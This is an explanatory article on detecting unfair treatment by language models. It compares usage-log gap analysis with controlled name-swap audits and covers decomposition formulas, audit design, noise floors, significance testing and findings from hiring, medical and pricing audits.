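# Usage Logs and Controlled Audits as Ways to Detect Unfair Treatment by Language Models

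## What usage logs and controlled audits each measure

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write by processing a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and some employers have begun to use these models to rate job applications. Either use can produce worse results for one group of people than for another, and researchers have two main ways to check for this. They can study a usage log, a stored record of real requests to a deployed system and its responses, and compare what different groups received. Or they can run a controlled audit, an experiment in which they send the system requests that differ only in a chosen feature, such as the name of the person asking.

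An operator might suspect that its chatbot gives women worse answers than men. An analyst with access to the usage log could sample ten thousand conversations from the past month, have reviewers mark each answer good or poor, and find that men got good answers 84% of the time and women 66%. This gap describes what happened to real users and may be serious, but it doesn't establish the cause. The model might respond differently to women, or women might have asked more questions of a kind it handles badly for everyone. An outside auditor without access to the log could instead write five hundred questions and send each one twice, once from an account under the name Emily and once from an account under the name Greg. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the name, since the auditor changed nothing else. But the auditor made up the questions and can't know whether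 the women who use this chatbot ask similar ones.

### The résumé experiment

Social scientists developed the audit method before language models existed, to study discrimination by people, because the records they had could not show whether it had occurred. A labour survey contains fewer facts about a worker than an employer sees, so two workers who look alike in the data may look quite different to the person hiring. This problem is called confounding, in which a difference between the groups also affects the outcome and so distorts the comparison. One early remedy was to send pairs of trained actors, one from a minority and one White, to the same job interviews. But no two actors are alike in every way, and these actors knew the purpose of the study.

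Applications on paper avoid both problems. British researchers had been sending out matched applications on a small scale since 1970, but an American experiment made the method famous. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They altered real résumés from job sites so that none matched an actual person, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. To choose names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were far more common among African Americans but which many people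 did not read as African-American.

Most advertisements received four résumés, two strong and two weaker. The researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name, such as Jamal Jones, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Greg Baker. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names, so the first group needed about ten applications to get one callback and the second about fifteen. The researchers estimated that a White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of work experience would. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with African-American-sounding names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

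The names were assigned at random, so they caused the gap in callbacks. But the finding is narrow, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged. The study measured callbacks rather than job offers. Names only suggest race, so some employers may not have noticed the signal, and many African-Americans have names that don't suggest their race. The study also covered only newspaper advertisements, which are only one way of finding work. Audits of language models have the same limits, because auditors must also choose an outcome to score, a signal to vary and a set of requests to send.

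A correspondence audit is a controlled audit that uses fictitious applications or messages to signal group membership, usually by name. The name is one kind of demographic cue, which is anything in the input that signals a person's group. A dialect, a stated identity, or an earlier conversation that the system has kept can also be a cue.

### Unfair to whom, and in what sense

The employers in Boston and Chicago were judging applicants, whereas a chatbot that answers a woman's question about her own health is serving her, and would harm her in a different way. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of fairness. First-person fairness is fairness towards the person using the model. Third-person fairness is fairness towards someone the user asks the model to judge or describe, such as a job applicant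 or a borrower. Most earlier research concerned third-person fairness, but the OpenAI team noted that ordinary users may be more likely to write their own résumés with a chatbot than to screen other people's. One conversation can involve both kinds. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the model can serve Lakisha badly, describe Emily unfairly, or do both.

Passing a test for one kind of unfair treatment is no evidence about the other kind. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might never recommend against a Black applicant and still give poorer medical advice or more hedged career guidance to users whose messages suggest lower status. A clean résumé audit would therefore not show that the suspected chatbot treats its users fairly.

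American employment law has a second pair of terms that is closer to the difference between audits and logs. As the Supreme Court summarised it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which occurs when a policy disproportionately harms a protected group even though nobody meant it to discriminate. The disparate impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Court extended the statute to practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", as DeAngelo recounts in *Title VII's conflicting "twin pillars" in Ricci v. DeStefano*. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity, but the worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

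When a controlled audit changes only the sign of group membership and the outcome changes, the result is something like evidence of disparate treatment. The match is loose because the legal test depends on intent, and a company whose model picked up a pattern in training may not have intended to treat groups differently. A disparate-impact claim begins with a gap between groups in the records of real use. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a measure of this kind of gap from employers who use automated hiring tools. As Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an outside auditor must publish each group's selection rate as a fraction of the rate for the most-selected group.

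Federal agencies have recently turned away from the disparate-impact doctrine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced in its August 2026 *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to pursue disparate treatment where statutes allow. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its own guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII still contains the doctrine, and no agency can repeal it, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* stressed. For now, federal enforcers give less weight than before to a gap found in a log, and about the same weight to a difference found by swapping names.

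### The cue effect and the observed gap

Both measurements can be written down exactly. Let x be a request and let Y(x, name) be the outcome when that request arrives under a given name: 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, say, or a score. A chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, so Y here means the average over repeated runs. Call the groups A and B, with name a signalling the first and name b the second. The cue effect is the average change in the model's output when only the demographic cue changes:

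cue effect = average over x of [ Y(x, name b) − Y(x, name a) ]

A controlled audit averages the cue effect over requests that the auditor chooses. An auditor who writes 400 coding questions and 100 health questions measures the average effect for a population that asks about coding four times out of five, which may not match any real group of users.

The observed gap is the difference between the groups in the outcomes they actually received, whatever caused it. To take it apart, sort the requests in the log into kinds, t, such as coding and health. Write p_a(t) for the share of group A's requests that are of kind t; the whole set of shares is the group's request mix. Write μ_a(t) for the average outcome that group A received on that kind. Group A's overall average is then Σ p_a(t)μ_a(t), and group B's is Σ p_b(t)μ_b(t). Subtract the first from the second, then add and take away Σ p_b(t)μ_a(t),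 which is the average that group B's requests would have earned at group A's success rates. The result is

observed gap = Σ p_b(t)[μ_b(t) − μ_a(t)] + Σ [p_b(t) − p_a(t)]μ_a(t)

The first sum compares similar requests, as far as the sorting allows. It takes the difference between what B's members and A's members received for each kind of request, then averages those differences, weighted by how often B makes each kind. The second sum holds success rates at A's level and counts only the difference in what the groups ask for. It is negative when B asks more often for things that go badly.

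Demographers and economists have used this split for decades, mostly to study differences in wages and death rates, and it is named after Evelyn Kitagawa, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) states it in the same form. Economists often call the first sum the unexplained part and the second the explained part. Attributing the unexplained part to discrimination is a causal claim, and *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains that causal claims require conditions beyond the arithmetic.

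The first sum equals the cue effect only if the groups differ in nothing but the cue within each kind of request, which is a demanding condition. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of people searching for help with retirement planning. Younger users want advice for the start of a career and older users for the end of one, so a search engine could serve the older group worse on "retirement" without responding to anyone's age. Finer categories reduce the problem, but eventually each category holds too few requests to compare. The measure of satisfaction can also work differently for different groups. If an analyst counts a result as satisfying when the user stays on the page for thirty seconds, slow readers will look more satisfied than they are.

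Some differences within a category are hard to dismiss as distortion. Women and men may phrase the same question differently, and a model may respond to the phrasing. The first sum includes that response. A name swap leaves it out because the wording stays the same under both names, and Eloundou and colleagues list group differences in writing style and topic among the things their name-based method fails to capture. An analyst who wants to measure the effect of the name alone should remove the effect of phrasing, but one who wants to know how the system treats women should probably keep it.

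The weights must also match. The first sum weights each kind of request by B's real mix, while an audit uses whatever mix the auditor wrote. The mix makes no difference if the cue affects B equally on every kind of request. But suppose B's members get 5 points more than A's on coding and 5 points less on health. The effect is −3 points with a mix of 20% coding and 80% health, and +3 with the reverse mix. Two auditors could therefore report opposite signs for the same system, so some studies, including OpenAI's, resend real users' prompts with the users' names changed.

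The decomposition also depends on the choice of weights. One could just as well average the within-kind differences over A's mix and value the difference in mix at B's success rates, and the two parts would still add up to the same gap. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using hospital deaths among male and female intensive-care patients. They ran the decomposition both ways on 139 subsets of the data, some of them overlapping. With ordinary linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, though only two of those changes were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a modern pretrained model instead, this happened in 76 subsets, and the change was significant in 19. They recommend reporting both directions, which applies equally to a chatbot's logs.

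### Two invented chatbots

The numbers below are made up. Group A is men and group B is women. Each cell gives the share of the group's requests, followed by the share of those requests that got a good answer.

| | Coding | Health | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot, group A | 80% of requests, 90% good | 20% of requests, 60% good | 84% |
| First chatbot, group B | 20% of requests, 90% good | 80% of requests, 60% good | 66% |
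| Second chatbot, group A | 20% of requests, 90% good | 80% of requests, 60% good | 66% |
| Second chatbot, group B | 80% of requests, 85% good | 20% of requests, 55% good | 79% |

The first chatbot gives good answers 90% of the time on coding and 60% on health, regardless of who asks. Men ask about coding 80% of the time and health 20%, while women do the reverse, so women get good answers 18 percentage points less often overall. The first sum is zero because men and women get equally good answers on each topic. The second is (0.2 − 0.8) × 90 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 60 = −18, which is the entire gap. An audit that swapped names would correctly find that names have no effect. A log analyst who looked only at the overall averages would see that women received worse answers, but would be wrong to conclude that the model gave worse answers because the users were women.

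In the second chatbot, the model does penalise women, by 5 points on every request. Women ask mostly about coding and men mostly about health. The first sum is −5 and the second is +18, so women appear to be 13 points better off, and a reader of the averages would have no reason to suspect a problem. A name-swap audit would detect the 5-point penalty with any mix of questions, because the penalty is the same on every request.

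Mehrotra and colleagues examined 32 million views of results pages on Microsoft's search engine Bing. About 30% of older users' searches were navigational, meaning that the person wanted a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users' searches, and navigational searches are easier to satisfy. The raw measures favoured older users by a wide margin, but only a slight advantage remained after the researchers controlled for differences in what people searched for. The raw averages showed no gap between men and women. Because a different mix of searches could have hidden a real difference, the researchers applied the same controls before drawing a conclusion, and they still found no difference.

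Gaebler and colleagues measured both the observed gap and the cue effect on the same 801 real applications for teaching posts in Texas. They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the unaltered applications from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and if a 3 was enough, the groups did nearly equally well. The sample was too small for precise estimates, and the raw figures could not show whether the model was biased or the applicants' qualifications differed. So the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and had eight models rate them. Most of the models scored the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately above the White ones, and the female versions above the male. The experiment therefore established the direction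 of the cue effect, whereas the direction of the observed gap had depended on the cutoff for success.

The ratings could still have been unfair. When the team removed names, pronouns and other plain signs of identity, the differences in selection rates hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. A system that ignores names would pass a name-swap audit perfectly but could still penalize members of a group through their job history or dialect.

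### Is a gap that comes from the request mix unfair?

The first chatbot treats identical requests identically, and on one view that is enough to make it fair. Women did worse because of what they chose to ask about. The FTC makes a similar argument about disparities in general, quoting Justice Clarence Thomas's remark that imbalance can result from "any number of innocent private decisions". It adds that nearly every practice affects some groups more than others, so a rule against unequal outcomes would forbid almost everything and push companies into balancing results by race or sex. This concern partly applies to chatbots. An operator ordered to close the 18-point gap quickly could make coding answers worse for everyone. It could also put extra effort into health answers only when the user seems to be a woman, which would create a cue effect where none existed.

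Mehrotra and colleagues compare a search engine to a modern library that owes its users equal access to information. They imagine a search engine where people in their twenties make up 80% of the traffic and people over fifty make up 10%. If the company guides its decisions by average satisfaction, poor results on retirement planning will barely affect the average, and the older users who depend on those results will keep getting poor ones. The company's choice of metric would then lead it to neglect older users without anyone deciding to.

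Each term in the decomposition's second sum multiplies a difference in what users ask by a success rate. Users determine the first factor, but the operator has much control over the second. If the first chatbot's health answers became as good as its coding answers, the gap would vanish even if users asked the same questions and the operator paid no attention to their sex. Women's choice of questions therefore only partly explains the 18-point gap, which also depends on the chatbot answering health questions worse than coding questions.

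The reason the model does poorly on health questions then matters more than the size of the gap. Health questions may be harder, with rival systems doing no better, in which case the operator has something like an employer's defence of business necessity. Or the company may have focused on coding because its early customers were programmers, most of them men, and a fix may be affordable. Leaving the gap in place then looks much more like an employer's refusal to adopt a less harmful alternative. The stakes also matter because a poor answer about a drug dose can do more damage than a poor answer about a spreadsheet formula, and a scale of good and poor answers scores both the same.

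The quality of a model's earlier answers can affect what people ask it later. A woman who got bad coding answers in her first week may have stopped asking about code, and the log will then record a preference that the system helped to produce. If an analyst treats all of the gap that comes from differences in what groups ask about as "explained", they excuse that part of the gap without examining it.

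## How a name-swap audit is designed and analysed

To isolate the effect of a name, an auditor has to settle most of the audit's design before sending the first request. The auditor chooses which decision the model will make and about whom, which names will represent each group, which applications the names will appear on, and how many times each request will run. A mistake in any of these choices can produce a difference that has nothing to do with race or sex, or hide one that does.

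### The task and the base profiles

A base profile is the part of the input that stays the same under every name, such as a résumé, a credit file or a patient description. Gaebler and colleagues used real job applications, which had the variety of an actual applicant pool, but they had to find and replace every name, pronoun and other sign of identity. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 12 ready-made, name-free profiles in each of three areas: hiring, lending and medical triage. Invented profiles are easier to control, but results from only 12 per area are weak evidence of how a model would treat other profiles.

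The task must also leave the model something to decide. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate the pain of fictional patients. Each case in their pilot included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models copied that number every time. A copied number is the same for every patient, so it can't reveal a bias, and Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main study. The question of whether to offer an opioid had a milder form of the same problem. Nine of 17 model configurations offered one to the White male comparison patient at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for other patients to be offered one more often.

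### Why one name per group is not enough

The names have to signal the intended group. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, combined distinctive first names and surnames into 600 full names and asked 4,026 people in the United States what race, income, education and citizenship each one suggested. Auditors can use these ratings to drop names that people misread and to match the rest on perceived income, education and citizenship. But the ratings only show how people interpret the names. Gaebler and colleagues checked the models directly by prompting them for the race and gender of each altered applicant, and the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases.

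Even a well-validated name has other associations. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics, and found wide variation among names of the same race and gender. Suppose an audit compares only Emily with Lakisha, and Emily scores higher. The model may favour White women, or it may respond to something peculiar to one of those two names. Repeating the comparison many more times would measure the difference more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is correct.

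Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex, and compared every other patient with a White man called either Greg Baker or Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemma3, a small Google model, rated the other patients' pain an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's. With Todd Walsh, the difference was only 0.010. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have seemed to show a small but consistent tendency to take White men's pain less seriously, even though most of the difference came from one name.

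A simple model of the scores shows how to deal with this:

score = overall average + profile effect + γ (if group B) + name effect + noise

Here γ is the effect of the group, the name effect is what a particular name adds beyond the group effect, and noise is the variation between runs. With one name per group, the difference in average scores estimates γ plus the difference between the two name effects. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but not the name effects. With several names per group, the analyst can see how much scores vary between names in the same group, which indicates how large a difference between groups the name effects alone could produce.

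A random effect for names accounts for this. It treats the quirks as draws from a common distribution with an average of zero, estimates the spread of that distribution from the data, and widens the interval around γ accordingly. If the quirks have a standard deviation of s and each group has m names, they contribute s√(2/m) to the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. If s is 0.1 points, this contribution is 0.14 points with one name per group and 0.06 with five, however many times the auditor repeats each request.

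Each profile also gets a random intercept, which absorbs differences in résumé strength so that they don't obscure the comparison. This intercept doesn't allow for the name mattering more on some résumés than on others. To allow for that, the analyst must either let γ vary by profile or treat the profile as the unit of analysis. Young and Matthews did the latter in their larger study by first averaging the differences within each case.

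Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes, and included random intercepts for names and profiles in their analysis. When they repeated the analysis with each name left out in turn, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Quirks of individual names hardly mattered in their audit but accounted for most of gemma3's apparent effect, and an auditor can't know in advance which case will apply.

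### Putting every name on every profile

The safest arrangement is to put every name on every profile. Twelve profiles and 40 names make 480 applications. Every group then has the same set of qualifications, so differences in résumé strength cannot explain a gap between groups.

Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally introduced confounding into a controlled audit when they reran a subset of the hiring applications to test whether the wording of the instructions mattered. They used a schedule to assign names to profiles, but its cycle shared a common factor with the number of profiles, so each profile was repeatedly paired with the same few names. As a result, the profiles with Black names were weaker. Under the original instructions they had averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those with White names. One rewording then appeared to produce a penalty of 0.32 against Black applicants. When the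 researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the rewording's effect was −0.01. A reader who saw only the 0.32 penalty could not have detected the confounding.

### The prompt, the settings and the noise floor

The instructions must be identical for every group, which is easy to get wrong. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a clinical agent, a program in which a language model takes a patient's case through steps from triage to prescription. In a small pilot, the system declined a request about the comparison patient, so the researchers sent it again with added wording about the case being synthetic. The other patients' requests lacked that wording, so the researchers had to discard the prescribing results that had looked most like evidence of bias.

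The settings matter because most systems choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. Auditing at zero removes this randomness, but if the deployed system runs at a higher temperature, the audit tests a different system from the one people use. For example, a name that raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51% hardly changes the behaviour of a system that samples its answers, but at temperature zero it changes the answer from "no" to "yes" every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend auditing at the settings that real users get.

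The auditor then has to measure the noise floor, which is how often a model's answer changes when the same input is run again. To do this, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the 16 cases and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The two answers differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for intensive-care escalation and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, perhaps partly because the prompt gave no criteria for that decision. The overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, with no clear relation to model size or maker.

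All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and most of the instability came from a minority of close calls. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut the main model's floor by 39%. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the floor for three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons.

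Many audits report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the name or other sign of identity changes. A flip rate of 9% looks alarming until one learns that the floor is also 9%. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that such a model is fair. Let p be the probability of "yes" under name a and q the probability under name b. Two independent runs disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and a little algebra turns this into

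expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

The name's effect raises the expected flip rate above the average of the two noise floors by only the square of the difference in probability. If changing the name raises the chance of "yes" from 30% to 40%, the floors are 42% and 48%, their average is 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. A difference of ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to applicants, therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. If the chance rises from 60% to 70% instead, the expected flip rate is still 46%, but the floor for the first name is 48%. An auditor who measured only that floor would expect more flips from noise alone than the name swap produces.

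The two rates must also come from comparable runs. Young and Matthews gave both members of each pair the same random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. With the same seed, changing the patient's stated identity flipped 5.7% of gemma3's decisions about strong opioids, far below the floor of 17.9%, which they had measured with different seeds. When they used different seeds for the identity comparison too, 19.3% flipped.

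### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Scoring is simplest when the model must return a number or a yes or no, because free text has to be scored by another judge with its own biases. The auditor should also count unusable answers and check whether they are more common for one group than another. The auditor then estimates the direction and size of the difference between groups, which the flip rate does not measure.

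Take an invented audit of 1,000 matched pairs, in which the model decides whether to interview each applicant. In 900 pairs it makes the same decision under both names. In 60 it interviews only the applicant with name A, and in 40 only the one with name B. The flip rate is 10%, but the net effect is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of A. The standard error is

√[60 + 40 − (60 − 40)²/1,000] / 1,000 ≈ 0.00998

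or just under one percentage point. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.04 to 3.96 points. It barely excludes zero, and the result is even less secure than that suggests. The exact McNemar test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, asks how often 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The answer is 5.7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard.

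Pairing has already narrowed the interval considerably here. If the auditor had treated the answers as two separate samples of 1,000, with interview rates of 51% and 49%, the interval would have run from about −2.4 to 6.4 points. A similar choice decided the outcome in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), where a formula that treated related estimates as independent would have flagged none of 34 companies' prices. The corrected formula cut the standard errors to about 8% of their former size and raised one Geico company's test statistic from 0.58 to 7.09, well above the significance threshold of about 2.

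The calculation for the 1,000 pairs assumes that they are independent, but in most audits they aren't. Suppose they came from 50 résumés with 20 pairs each. If a name matters more on some résumés than others, pairs from the same résumé will tend to give similar results. With a modest correlation of 0.05 within each résumé, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the interval widens to about −0.7 to 4.7 points. The interval now includes zero, so the same answers provide little evidence of an effect. Differences between individual names would widen it further.

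For this reason, more profiles usually help more than more repetitions. Young and Matthews point out that with only six cases as independent units, the smallest p-value their two-sided test can produce is 2/64, or about 0.03. Even if all six cases differ in the same direction, the result cannot remain significant after a correction for seven comparisons. To find effects that cancel out in the average, the auditor also needs repeated runs under both names on each kind of profile.

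### Many comparisons

An audit with four groups, three tasks and three question formats has 36 differences to test. At the 5% level, an unbiased model would show about two significant differences by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 84% if the tests were independent. Auditors therefore correct for the number of tests in one of two common ways. The Holm method limits the chance of any false finding by comparing the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/k, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

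The auditor also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews applied Holm to sets of seven comparisons within each model configuration and outcome, and Benjamini-Hochberg to all 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. Six differences survived the first correction and none survived the second. Both results are valid, but a hospital about to install one model has reason to care about the first, while a reader asking whether such models are biased in general should probably give more weight to the second. Choosing the main test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, at least stops the auditor from picking whichever grouping gives the preferred answer.

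### When an audit finds no difference

A result that fails to reach significance may mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true effect that the audit would detect 80% of the time, and it is about 2.8 times the standard error. For the 1,000 pairs above, even without clustering, it is 2.8 points. If the true effect were 2 points, the audit would miss it about half the time, and the auditor would need almost 2,000 pairs to detect it 80% of the time.

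A planted disparity tests sensitivity more directly. The auditor adds a bias of known size to the data and checks whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical-triage rankings:

| Size of planted disparity | Size recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

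The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the two smaller ones can't be distinguished from zero. The audit would therefore have detected the larger effects but could have missed those of 0.10 or less. Planting a bias in the rankings tests only the analysis, not whether the models detected the names. A more demanding test is to plant the bias in the model itself. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Audit Me If You Can* by training a hate-speech detector on data in which they had reversed the labels of comments about marginalised groups.

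An auditor needs an equivalence test to claim that a difference is negligible. The auditor first sets a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If the 90% interval lies entirely between minus and plus the margin, the auditor can reject both a larger positive effect and a larger negative one, each at the 5% level. In the worked example, the 90% interval before clustering runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the effect counts as negligible with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. The interval also excludes zero, so a difference can be statistically detectable and still negligible under the chosen margin.

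The conclusion then depends on the margin, and auditors should have to justify their choice. Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on the disparities reported in an earlier study, which suited their question of whether those disparities would recur in other fields. Young and Matthews first allowed one point on the pain scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as clinically important. They conceded that this was generous for a study of bias and added margins of a half and a quarter of a point. For a decision such as hiring, where a small penalty could recur across thousands of applicants, a margin based on what one individual would notice seems too wide.

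### What it costs

Each design choice multiplies the number of requests. Vohra and Ravikiran used 7,200 requests to rate 480 applications in each of three areas with five models, and their whole study took 40,726. Bellibatlu and colleagues needed 800 calls (16 cases, ten runs and five calls per run) to measure the noise floor for one clinical agent. A small pilot is a poor guide to how many cases an audit needs. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases would yield 25 flipped pairs when the name has no effect, and got 184 using the noise floor from four cases but 289 using the floor from sixteen.

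Auditing a model on a short task costs little. Young and Matthews analysed 58,080 responses. They ran many of the models on their own machine and paid $14.68 for the responses from commercial services. Agents that take many steps, or models that reason at length, cost more per answer. Adaptive methods can sometimes reduce the number of requests. Hartmann and colleagues used stand-in models to find the inputs that would most reduce uncertainty. In their hate-speech test, they reached an error of 0.02 with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. They measured accuracy gaps between groups on labelled comments, so the reduction may not carry over to name swaps.

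### The problem of unequal variance

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to a perfectly matched audit. An employer who reads a résumé must guess at qualities it doesn't show. Suppose employers believe that two groups are equally good on average in these qualities but that one group varies more. If the employer interviews anyone whose total quality seems likely to clear a threshold, the two groups will get different callback rates even though the employer penalizes neither.

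Suppose the unseen qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, and every résumé in the audit falls one unit below the threshold for an interview. An applicant then needs unusually good unseen qualities to get an interview. Extreme values are more common in group B, so about 25% of B's applicants get one, against 16% of A's. If the résumés are one unit above the threshold instead, only unusually bad unseen qualities can rule an applicant out, and the rates are 75% for B and 84% for A. The difference in spread can also hide discrimination. If the employer marks B's applicants down by half a unit in the first case, both groups get interviews 16% of the time, and the audit detects no difference.

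Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, proposed a correction. In his model the probability of a callback is

Φ[(βx + γ − c)/σ]

where x is the quality of the résumé, β is how much that quality counts, c is the threshold, γ is the penalty or bonus for the applicant's group, σ is the spread of unseen qualities, and Φ converts the result to a probability under the bell curve. An audit with résumés of a single quality can't separate γ from σ. But a larger σ also weakens the effect of résumé quality on callbacks. If the auditor sends both strong and weak résumés, and if quality counts equally for both groups, the ratio of the two groups' responses to quality reveals the ratio of their spreads, and γ follows. The equal-β assumption carries much of the weight, since employers might simply give Black applicants less credit for the same qualification. With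 several qualifications the analyst can test it in part, because a difference in spread should weaken all of them in the same proportion.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent both strong and weak résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their gap of about 3 percentage points. He estimated that employers' lower valuation of applicants with African-American-sounding names caused a penalty of 5.4 to 8.6 points, and that a larger assumed spread offset part of it. The difference in spread was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the original study understated discrimination. *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to ten experiments. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost significance or changed sign.

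In an audit of a language model, the auditor controls the whole input, so the measured cue effect remains valid, but the objection limits what the auditor can infer from it. The model may have learned to treat one group's unseen qualities as more variable. If so, its yes-or-no decisions could favour one group when all the profiles are weak and the other when they are all strong. Neumark regards such a difference as an artefact of standardising the applicants, distinct from discrimination that would carry over to real hiring. An auditor should still report the effect, because this distinction may matter little to an applicant whom the model rejects because of her name.

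This problem is easier to remedy with a model than with employers. An auditor can include profiles across the full range of quality the system will be given, and report the effect at each level. Asking for a score as well as a decision also helps, because the distortion comes from the threshold. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as prices, because if the offer rises in step with perceived quality, a difference in spread alone doesn't change the average. A rating from 1 to 5 only approximates such an outcome, since a model that gives nearly every applicant a 3 or a 4 is still applying a threshold.

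## What controlled audits have found in hiring, medicine and everyday advice

The first audits of language models' decisions produced contradictory results. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, varied the demographics of the people concerned across 70 kinds of decision. According to *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), they found a bias in favour of minorities. That paper's own audit, first released in 2024, mostly found the opposite. Salinas and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a number concerning a named person, such as how much to offer for the person's bicycle, what salary to propose, or how likely the person was to win an election. They ran every combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 responses. When the prompt gave no other details, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or a car if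 the seller's name was common among Black Americans, and lower offers to women than to men. Across all the scenarios except sports, names associated with Black women did worst. In basketball, the model favoured Black athletes. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave broadly similar results.

The gaps depended on how much information the prompt gave. When it included the bicycle's market value, GPT-4 suggested almost the same offer whatever the seller's name, and similar figures removed the gaps in most other scenarios too. Descriptions without a figure removed gaps less reliably. Adding a house's size and location created a racial gap that was absent without those details, and some of GPT-4's answers stated the assumption that a White owner lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. A model with little information about a person seems to rely on what it has learned about the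 group. Résumés contain much more information, which may be one reason the gaps in résumé audits tend to be smaller.

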